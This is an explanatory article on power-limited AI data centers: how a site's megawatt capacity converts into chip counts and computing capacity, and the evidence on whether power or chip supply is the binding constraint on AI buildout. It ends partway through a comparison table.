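# Power-limited AI data centers: how fixed-megawatt sites absorb efficiency gains, and what their power draw reveals about training scale

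## How a data center turns megawatts into computation

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The largest sites have grown even though their chips do more calculation per unit of electricity each year. Why have more efficient chips not made the sites smaller, and what can an outsider learn from the power a site draws?

When electricity is the scarce input, a developer installs as many of the best available chips as the site can power, so more efficient chips increase the amount of computation without changing the power draw. An outsider who knows a site's power and chip type can therefore roughly estimate its computing capacity. This gives only a loose upper bound on the size of any one training run, the continuous computation that produces one version of a model.

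Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that hardware has become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. Each year, the power record has therefore grown about 2.3-fold and the computing record about 3.3-fold, so computation per unit of power has risen by some 43%, close to the gain expected from better hardware alone. The leading sites used the whole efficiency gain for extra computation and added more power as well.

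Longer and broader comparisons show the same pattern. In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer, at 13 MW. Epoch AI later put xAI's Colossus at 280 MW. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power consumed per AI task is falling rapidly, yet the electricity demand of all data centers rose 17% that year as more people used AI and took up energy-hungry uses such as agents. However, these figures include new sites and sites still under construction, so they cannot show by themselves what happens at a site with a fixed power supply.

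### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. It is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 1 GW, the size of the largest AI data centers now in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 1 GW is also the demand of around a million US homes.

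Published power figures for data centers usually give capacity, the most power a site can draw. Actual consumption is lower, averaging 60–80% of capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, because of idle time and maintenance. A 1 GW site running at full capacity all year would use 8.8 million MWh, but by that estimate it uses between 5.3 and 7.0 million. Energy use matters for fuel, emissions and the electricity bill. Capacity is the better guide to how many chips the site holds, because the power supply must support all of them running at once.

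Announced capacity can also be confusing because large sites open in stages and companies do not always say which stage a number refers to. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as having the most power in November 2026. Its computers can draw about 1,037 MW today and will be able to draw about 1,925 MW once Amazon completes the site in 2028.

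A site's power limit is the most electrical power it can draw given its grid connection, any power plants of its own, its cooling equipment and its permits.

### From the grid to the chip

A data center gets electricity from the grid over high-voltage lines, from power plants on site, or from both. On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, mostly means natural gas turbines, which are fairly cheap, quick to build and able to run all day. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later for more power. Even sites that start with on-site power almost always get a substation, where transformers lower grid electricity to a voltage the buildings can use.

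Diesel generators stand by in case the main supply fails. Plans for one of Amazon's data centers for Anthropic include 238 of them. They do not normally add to the power available for computing, because US air-pollution rules impose heavy permitting requirements above 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that generators totaling about a gigawatt could emit that much within a few hours.

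Some of the electricity entering a data center's buildings runs the cooling and lights, and some turns to heat in the equipment that converts and distributes it. The rest, called IT power, reaches the servers and network equipment. The servers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts (kW). The GB200 NVL72, a rack from the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, draws more than 100 kW and holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the last stage of the rack's power supply is a set of eight power shelves, each able to deliver up to 33 kW. The GPUs use only part of the rack's power, because the servers also contain general-purpose processors, memory and networking parts.

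Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a stream of water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. The cooling has to match the heat produced, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's IT power from satellite pictures of its fans. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

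The standard measure of the overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by IT power. A PUE of 1.0 means that every watt reaches the computers. Operators normally report PUE as an average over a period, and Google's was 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The ratio at full load, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls peak PUE, is more useful for working out how many chips a site can hold. It tends to be somewhat higher than the average because cooling takes more power on hot days. Unless it has evidence for another value, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

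The 1.4 is a rough estimate that Epoch AI obtained by averaging two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for sites with NVIDIA chips. At least the first is an average PUE rather than a peak one, so the true peak could be a little higher.

### From facility power to chips

With these terms in place, three steps lead from a site's power to its computing speed. Epoch AI uses them to estimate the capacity of sites whose owners do not disclose it:

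IT power = total facility power / peak PUE

Chip count = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Peak speed = chip count × FLOP/s per chip

Chip power is the maker's rating for one AI chip. Server overhead accounts for everything else inside the servers. For NVIDIA's GB200 system it is 1.53, meaning a server draws 1.53 watts for each watt its GPUs draw. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that link racks, and adds another 14%. The two multiply to 1.74, which Epoch AI also applies to chips from other makers. For servers with NVIDIA's older H100 chip, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses 1.82.

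Multiplying 1.74 by a peak PUE of 1.4 shows that a site of this type needs 2.44 watts of supply for every watt of chip power. The chips use about 40% of the total, the other parts of the servers some 22%, the remaining IT equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses 29%. At a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, the chips' share rises to 48%. Both shares are below half, in line with Ostrovsky's general statement in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

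The third step needs a unit of computation, the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a site, while FLOP measures the total computation in a training run. Recent frontier runs, which train the most capable models, take around 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky.

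A chip has several peak speeds because it works faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS, or 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that forces half the values to zero and skips the calculations involving them. Developers hardly ever use sparsity because it makes models less accurate (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). The realistic peak is therefore half the listed number, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

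That speed is also the basis for comparing sites with different chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100 at its peak 8-bit speed, so a site's H100e is its total peak 8-bit speed divided by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The unit leaves out memory and networking, and the number of H100s a chip counts as depends on the number format. NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, has a peak 8-bit speed of 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it counts as almost nine H100s. With 16-bit numbers, it would count as only about four.

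### From computing speed to a training run

One more formula connects a site to the models that come out of it:

Total training FLOP = peak speed × share of the site used × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve on the calculations training requires. They lose the rest to delays such as waiting for data from one another. The share of the site used by a training run matters because operators can split a data center among customers and run many jobs at once.

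Every factor in these formulas is uncertain. The power limit may rise after a site opens, and an operator may find ways to fit more computation under it. An outsider may misjudge the facility's power, the overheads or the type of chip. Outsiders have even less evidence about a training run's share of the site, its utilization and its duration, because none of these changes how the building looks. Setting a legal threshold in megawatts means making assumptions about all of these factors.

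### A worked example: 1 GW

An example facility has a total power of 1 GW, a peak PUE of 1.4 and only GB200 racks. These racks use NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips, for which Chu and colleagues give a range of 1,000–1,400 watts per chip. The example uses the midpoint of 1,200 watts. NVIDIA lists a GB200 rack at 720 petaFLOPS in 8-bit format, or 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each of its 72 chips. Without sparsity, the figure per chip is half that, 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which SemiAnalysis also lists.

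| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW / 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Chip count | 714 MW / (1,200 W × 1.74) | about 342,000 chips |
| Peak speed | 342,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents | 1.71 × 10^21 / 1.979 × 10^15 | about 864,000 H100e |

The chips draw about 410 of the site's 1,000 MW. NVIDIA's design guide supports the second step. It allows 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks, or 576 chips, which is 2,083 watts of IT power per chip, compared with 2,088 in the table. This checks the arithmetic more than the assumptions, because Epoch AI took its IT overhead from the same NVIDIA design. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the site could power about 399,000 chips, raising the total to just over a million H100e.

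Dividing 864,000 H100e by 714 MW gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's estimates for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, 769,000 H100e and 636 MW, give almost exactly the same ratio. New Carlisle, where Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, has only about 790 H100e per megawatt and ranks first in the world by power but third by computation.

Suppose the owner fills the same building with Rubin chips at 1,800 watts, the lower of their two default power settings, and the overheads stay the same. Still limited to 1 GW, the site would hold fewer chips, about 228,000, but they would amount to as much as 2 million H100e.

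The last formula gives a much wider range of results. At an illustrative utilization of 40%, a run that occupies half the GB200 site for 90 days uses 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A run that occupies a tenth of the site for 30 days uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, one fifteenth as much, although the site's chips and one-gigawatt capacity are the same.

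## What it means for power to be the binding constraint

The 1 GW example assumed that the owner could buy as many chips as the site could run. An owner with too few chips would leave some of the power unused, so an estimate of the site's computation based on its power capacity would be too high. The argument about efficiency therefore depends on whether developers are short of power or of something else.

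### The value of one more megawatt

A constraint is binding when loosening it slightly, with everything else unchanged, would raise output. Power is the binding constraint on a data center if one more megawatt would yield more computation while one more chip would not. For a site with one type of chip:

Peak speed = FLOP/s per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (power limit / power per chip)

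In the 1 GW example, each chip needs 2.92 kW, including all overheads. If chips are plentiful, one more megawatt lets the site run another 342 chips, or about 864 H100e. If the owner can get only 300,000 chips, the site needs about 877 MW, so another megawatt would add no computing capacity, but another chip would add 2.5 H100e.

Economists call the gain from slightly loosening a constraint its shadow price. For power, this is the extra profit from one more megawatt after paying for the chips that use it. It is zero when a site already has more power than its chips need.

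A careful developer orders just enough chips to fill the site, so adding only power or only chips is no use. The binding constraint is then whichever takes longer to get. Companies can build both power plants and chip factories given ten years, so the claim that power is the binding constraint is only clear for a particular place and period.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, used a model to estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. That is more than $5 million per megawatt. The model covers delays from any cause, so the figure measures the value of power only at sites where a lack of power causes the delay.

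Revenue per megawatt is higher still. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), puts Anthropic's implied revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt, or tens of millions per megawatt. Much of that has to pay for equipment, since a gigawatt of computing capacity can cost tens of billions (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

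Electricity is cheap by comparison. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives the average US household rate as $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. Even at that rate, drawing a megawatt all year would cost $1.4 million. A developer can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity but has difficulty getting it soon enough.

### Generation, connection and permission

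People who say AI lacks power can mean that the grid has too few power plants, that connecting to it takes too long, or that the developer can't get permission to build, and each of these problems has its own remedy.

A grid needs enough power plants to meet the highest demand of the year, plus a reserve in case some fail, so much of its capacity is idle at other times. In 2024, according to Works in Progress, 42% of capacity went unused for half the time on the ERCOT grid, which supplies 90% of Texas's electricity. Shortages of generation usually occur during a small number of peak hours, so either new plants or lower peak demand can relieve them.

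Connecting to the grid can take years even where there is enough electricity. The grid operator first simulates how a new plant or data center would change flows at peak demand, and the utility then builds any necessary upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for this process in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Data centers go through a similar but separate queue, so those figures are only indirect evidence about their waits. Equipment causes further delay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

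Permission is also a separate matter, because a town can refuse a data center even if there is a substation next door. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that US voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. New York State had already paused new data centers that summer.

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting to the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect generation itself to be a major bottleneck. Part of this disagreement is about labels, since a grid operator sees a finished power plant stuck in a queue as missing generation, while the plant's owner sees it as a connection problem. In PJM, the largest US grid, many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more. Suppliers there paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future capacity. Works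 in Progress says that connecting 30% of the waiting projects would have cut that bill by 63%.

### Evidence that power binds

The most quoted comparison comes from the insurance broker Howden. Since 2000, as Arshad reports, power to US data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. But data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth equals about 1% of grid capacity, half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, the yearly increase in data center power would exceed the capacity added to the grid starting around 2030.

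The gap opens sooner when a forecast accounts for other new customers and for plants that cannot run at the peak, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' does. In their forecast, the United States adds 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. Firm generating capacity, the part a grid can rely on when supplies are short, grows by only about 15 GW a year at first and somewhat over 20 GW a year by the end of the decade.

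Solar plants and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but they add little to this total. Solar plants all produce power at about the same hours, so each new one helps less in the evening. Four-hour batteries also become less useful as a grid gets more of them, because the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

They then calculate headroom, the room left for new customers:

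Headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserve

By this measure, US headroom is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. In an early example, PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 secured about 134.5 GW, which left a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW.

Negative headroom means that a grid has less reserve than its rules require. Operators can still connect customers, but doing so raises the risk of blackouts. The forecast also covers only the grid, and it projects that on-site generation will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Morgan Stanley goes further and, as Bryant reports, expects developers through 2028 to have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expects companies to sell.

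Delayed projects are weaker evidence that power is the constraint, because a project can also be late for lack of workers, money or a permit. Amazon, for example, is so short of plumbers and electricians in West Texas that it is paying for housing to keep them near the site. Bryant, citing the research firm Currence, writes that half of the large data centers announced for 2026 have yet to break ground. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 GW of campuses planned for the year was under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think such headlines are often overblown, and they still count 21 GW of additions.

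Technology executives have said that they want more electricity than they can get. Works in Progress quotes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang as saying "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Both were talking about plans, and Huang sells chips partly on their efficiency.

In October 2026, Business Insider reported from internal Amazon documents that the company was storing racks of NVIDIA's GB300 chips in warehouses because some US sites could not power them. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected to take about $5 billion of these racks in August and roughly $3 billion every month afterwards, before the sites were ready to install them. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese account of the same documents by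 龙, adds that the halls had space for more racks but too little power to switch them on. Amazon also keeps a dashboard of secured power that it might lose, for instance by missing a construction deadline.

An Amazon spokesperson said that storing hardware near a site until the power is ready is "best business practice". The dollar figures count all the racks Amazon takes early, including any it installs soon afterwards, so they do not measure the value of idle chips. Even so, storing hardware for this reason is direct evidence that power is the binding constraint at particular sites.

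### Why connection queues overstate demand

Queue totals look like even stronger evidence that power is the binding constraint. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, according to Works in Progress. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served, from all its customers, was 85.9 GW.

Many of those data centers will never be built. A request costs little compared with the project, so developers file before they have customers, and some request connections for one project in several places to find out which is cheapest. They learn the price of the grid upgrades only after the operator's study, and many then withdraw. Developers eventually withdrew 72% of all requests to connect to US grids since 2000. If ERCOT's data centers withdrew at the same rate, about 40 GW would remain, which is almost half of ERCOT's record demand. This is only an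 illustration, because the historical rate may not hold for data centers.

Speculative requests still delay real ones. Grid operators study projects largely in order of arrival, and when one drops out, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Longer waits lead developers to file more speculative requests. Several operators have raised deposits and begun studying projects in groups, but the backlog has still grown. The length of a queue is therefore better evidence of how slow connection is than of how much electricity AI needs.

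Goldman Sachs similarly expects only 50–60% of planned data center capacity to come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

### Can developers buy their way out?

Epoch AI argued against this view in its December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, saying that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe because developers can pay for gas plants, solar power and flexible grid connections. It reasoned that electricity is cheap relative to the computation it supports, so a developer who earns tens of millions of dollars from a megawatt can accept inefficient generators or pay several times the normal rate. On this view, the need for power raises costs somewhat but doesn't stop construction.

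Orders placed since then support the argument. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation for AI, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter. Buyers had feared that the few makers of large gas turbines could not keep up, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say this supply limit proved far easier to overcome than expected, because companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä supplied other kinds of generator.

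Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government, replies that money cannot buy equipment that factories lack the capacity to make. Large gas turbines now commonly take more than five years to arrive, and high-voltage transformers have recently taken at least as long. Horton accepts that solar panels and batteries could quickly supply a 100 MW data center, but at gigawatt scale they too need custom-made transformers.

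Manufacturers are reluctant to expand because an earlier boom left them with too much capacity. US companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but demand fell, and the transformer maker ABB closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

The 75 GW of orders show that buyers will pay, but not that the equipment will be running on time. SemiAnalysis itself warns that turning an order into a finished project is slow and risky. Epoch AI's argument is strongest over several years and for developers with plenty of money, and much weaker for a company that needs a gigawatt next summer.

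### Flexible connections

A flexible connection lets a customer use the grid if the customer agrees to cut its draw when supplies are short. This can save years of waiting, because the upgrades that delay new connections are often needed only for a few peak hours.

Duke University researchers estimated in February 2025 that US grids could take roughly 100 GW of new data centers without new plants or lines if those data centers gave up 0.5% of the electricity they would otherwise use in a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025). That equals about 44 hours at full power. The data centers would spread the reduction over fewer than 200 hours a year, cutting their draw by an average of 25% for two hours at a time.

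This is compatible with the forecast of negative headroom, because a grid with no room for a customer that insists on full power at the peak can still have plenty for one that cuts its use then. However, the 100 GW is a total for whole regions, and a particular site may still lack a strong enough line. Data centers would also use up the 100 GW in less than five years if they kept growing at the rate SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the article, runs a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

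Flexibility seems worthwhile for developers, because giving up 0.5% of a site's electricity is a small loss compared with losing more than 5% of its value to a year's delay. AI companies have also become less strict about the almost uninterrupted service that data centers promise their customers, which is the usual objection to flexibility. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of the AI data centers it builds for itself, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, twice the full-power equivalent of the cuts in the Duke estimate.

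Grid rules have been slower to change. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that when a data center has its own batteries and generators, planners often assume that everything will draw from the grid at once. The developer must then wait for grid upgrades sized for a peak that its own equipment could prevent.

Texas changed this for some sites in July 2026. Under the new rules, a data center that brings its own new generation can, for example, have 1,000 MW of computers and other equipment while agreeing never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this flexibility could free tens of gigawatts nationwide, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow it in the near term.

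### The case that chips bind

Many of the companies closest to chip production say the shortage is in chips. In January 2026, C.C. Wei, chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), said he had asked cloud companies about their electricity. They told him they had begun arranging it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck, according to a transcript quoted by the newsletter Stratechery.

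*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) describes a shortage of manufacturing capacity at TSMC, which makes the processors for all the main AI chip families. In 2026, those families were moving to the same set of manufacturing processes, N3. The paper forecast that AI would take almost 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, pushing out most phone and computer chips. TSMC had to build clean rooms before it could install more machines, and the analysts expected demand to keep exceeding supply for two years.

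AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. SK Hynix, the leading producer, reportedly sold out its entire 2026 output, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion because of memory costs.

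Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, was the main bottleneck in earlier years. Chiam and colleagues found that packaging capacity was tight but easing, because other firms can do some of the work and TSMC has no reason to package more processors than it can make.

The same test of a binding constraint applies within the chip supply. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make about 700,000 more NVIDIA Rubin chips if it moved a quarter of its N3 phone production to AI. Those chips would be useless without extra memory. If that memory were available, they would need about 3 GW, at 1,800 watts per chip and the overheads in the 1 GW example, so easing the chip shortage would soon strain the electricity supply.

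Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called chip production "a binding constraint" on AI computing in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). In June, Wei said that demand had exceeded what TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

By October, investors had begun to worry that there would be more chips than customers had the power and money to use. TSMC responded that it had checked its customers' finances, construction and electricity supply, and had sent a team to inspect progress in the United States. It also said that demand still exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027, according to 박's (2026) Korean report on the call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

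That month Morgan Stanley's analysts said companies did not have enough places to put all the chips they were making. TSMC had an interest in calming its shareholders, but it would also bear the cost of any factories nobody needed. Both claims can be true, because TSMC was describing worldwide orders and Morgan Stanley's shortfall concerns US sites through 2028. Customers may order more chips than TSMC can make and still lack sites with power for some of them.

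### Telling the shortages apart

The clearest sign that power is the binding constraint is that chips sit in warehouses until data halls have electricity. If powered halls stand empty until chips arrive, the constraint is chips instead. Prices and how operators treat old chips offer further clues.

| What to observe | If power binds | If chips bind |
|---|---|---|
| Idle assets | Chips wait for powered halls | Powered halls wait for chips |
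| Prices | Buyers pay heavily for early power | Chip and memory prices rise |
| Older chips | Owners remove them to free power | Owners keep them running |

Amazon's warehouses pass the first test for power, but they also point to a shortage of chips. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they were delivered to a data center. According to 龙, it now takes ownership earlier because competition for NVIDIA's chips is so fierce that Amazon might otherwise lose them. A buyer who could get chips at any time would have less reason to store them. The evidence that chips are the binding constraint is also incomplete, because it consists of unfilled orders and high prices rather than powered halls standing empty.

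Rental prices show that working computers are scarce, but not which part is missing. Renting NVIDIA's B200 chip cost $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% more than at its low in January. Bryant notes that owners could ease the shortage of sites by replacing older chips with NVIDIA's latest models. Yet the old A100 still rents well, which suggests that many owners cannot get enough new chips or do not find replacement worth the cost.

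NVIDIA's actions suggest that it expects buildings and power to matter more. It has given a $105 billion guarantee to help SB Energy, a developer with no operating data centers yet, build sites for OpenAI, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. NVIDIA's latest financial report also lists shortages of land, power, buildings and capital as possible limits on its business.

Whether power or chips are the binding constraint varies by region and company. In Northern Virginia, the utility was quoting waits of more than seven years in early 2025 for data centers above 100 MW, while ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects new power plants faster than any other US grid operator. China is short of advanced chips. Companies that arranged electricity years ago can be waiting for chips from TSMC, while newcomers with chips on order wait for a substation. Amazon operates 13.9 GW of data centers, more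 than any rival, and has been short of both chips and power.

The binding constraint also changes within a year. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that a shortage of chips had replaced earlier constraints, including power. By October, Amazon had racks it could not switch on, and TSMC still could not fill its orders.

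## How fixed a site's power limit is

A power shortage affects a developer's choice of chips only if it lasts. A developer who could get another 200 MW within weeks would order it, along with the chips to use it. In practice, the wait for more power ranges from a few months to more than seven years, depending on which part of the site sets the limit and whether the site is a finished building or one stage of a growing campus.

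### What sets the limit at one site

Several ceilings apply to a site at once, and the lowest one counts:

IT power limit = the smaller of (power supply / peak PUE) and cooling capacity

A site's power supply is what it can take from the grid plus what it can generate itself. In the 1 GW example, the supply allowed 714 MW of IT power, so the cooling had to remove about 714 MW of heat. If that cooling has no spare capacity, an owner who adds 200 MW of gas turbines and nothing else can't run any more chips. To use the new supply, the owner would also need enough extra cooling to remove about 143 MW of heat.

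The grid's share depends on a connection agreement, in which the utility promises to deliver up to a set number of megawatts, often in stages. To raise that number, the developer must go through the connection queue again, which can take years and cost a lot of money. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers often have to post large deposits or letters of credit, or sign take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay whether or not they use the power. The data center company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars in 2026 for such obligations. Many utilities, by contrast, face no penalty for delivering late. A take-or-pay contract gives the owner another reason to use every megawatt, because leaving some idle saves little.

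The site also needs transformers and high-voltage breakers, the switches that cut the current when something fails. Large transformers can take five years or more to arrive, so a developer who plans to expand may install bigger ones at the start. In that case, the contract sets a lower limit than the transformers do.

Cooling is quicker to change. When Epoch AI estimates a new building's opening date, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It uses a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Adding chillers beside an existing building therefore probably takes months, if the site has room and water for them. The cooling limit is also less exact than a contractual limit, since the same equipment removes more heat when its fans run faster.

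Backup generators limit a site's power only if the operator promises nearly uninterrupted service, and so won't run more computers than the generators can power during an outage. The operator can buy more generators or accept more downtime, as Meta does at many of its AI sites.

Air permits limit how much pollution a site's generators and turbines may emit. They matter little for a site that runs on grid power and tests its diesel generators a few hours a year, but a site with its own gas plant cannot add turbines without a permit. US federal law gives regulators a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution, and preparing the application takes more time.

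| What sets the limit | How to raise it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection agreement | New study and grid upgrades | Several years |
| Transformers and breakers | Order custom equipment | Up to five years or more |
| Cooling plant | Add chillers or cooling towers | Months |
| Backup generators | Add units or accept more downtime | Months, plus any permit |
| Air permit | File a new application | About a year |

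Chips last about as long as the slowest of these changes takes. NVIDIA launched the A100 in 2020 and customers were still renting it in late 2026, so owners can rent out a chip for six years. An owner can expand the cooling well within that time, but a larger grid connection requested when the chips arrive may not be ready until they are due for replacement. New chips come out about every two years, so the owner of a grid-connected building can usually treat its power limit as fixed when planning for the next generation.

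### A finished building, a campus and a fleet

Epoch AI's estimates show that a finished site's capacity tends to change little. Google's data center in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s (80,000 H100e). Epoch AI gave it the same capacity in November 2025 and May 2026. The first Colossus, in Memphis, doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e in its first six months and reached about 280,000 in July 2025. After a temporary dip, it was back at about 280,000 in May 2026.

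These flat lines are better evidence about power than about computation. Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power, so a flat line mainly means that nobody saw new buildings or cooling equipment. If an operator replaced the chips without changing the exterior, the replacement could easily go unnoticed.

A campus built in phases, by contrast, can keep gaining power for years. New Carlisle went from no working computers in early May 2025 to 300,000 H100e by late June, 470,000 by December and 690,000 by the following March. The first chips there will still be fairly new when Amazon finishes the campus in 2028, with almost twice its present power. Amazon's site in Madison, Mississippi, stayed at about 210,000 H100e for a year while Amazon built the next phase, so a plateau can mean either a finished site or a pause between phases.

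Phases can also arrive earlier or later than planned. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to reach a million H100e by October, but its late-November estimate was 770,000. Colossus 2, near the first Colossus, exceeded Epoch AI's June forecast of 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's November 6 ranking put it at 946 MW of IT power, behind New Carlisle. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that it had 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, the most in the world by both measures.

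The limit on a company's whole fleet is looser still, because the company can start new sites while its old ones stay the same size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Elon Musk wants to increase the capacity of xAI, the AI company that now belongs to SpaceX, sevenfold to 10 GW by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. Musk's targets are often optimistic, but Epoch AI expects xAI's Colossus 2 to end up at 1,531 MW of IT power, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from other sites.

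Worldwide growth has been similarly fast. The total computing capacity of AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If those chips became about 40% more efficient each year, their combined power needs grew about 2.4-fold a year. More recent additions have grown more slowly, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

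*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each. The agency also says that electricity production and distribution are barely keeping up.

### What the record sites show

The growth of the largest site combines two things, more power and more computation from each megawatt. A doubling time converts to a yearly growth factor as follows:

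Growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Epoch AI's doubling times of seven months for computing and ten months for power are equivalent to the yearly growth of 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold mentioned at the start. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43-fold yearly growth in compute per megawatt.

The computing record doubles 1.71 times a year and the power record 1.2 times, so extra power accounts for 70% of the doublings and better use of each megawatt for 30%. At that pace, compute per megawatt doubles only about every 23 months. An owner with a fixed number of megawatts would be limited to this slower source of growth.

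An older dataset gives nearly the same split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

| Period and systems | Computing capacity | Power | Compute per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
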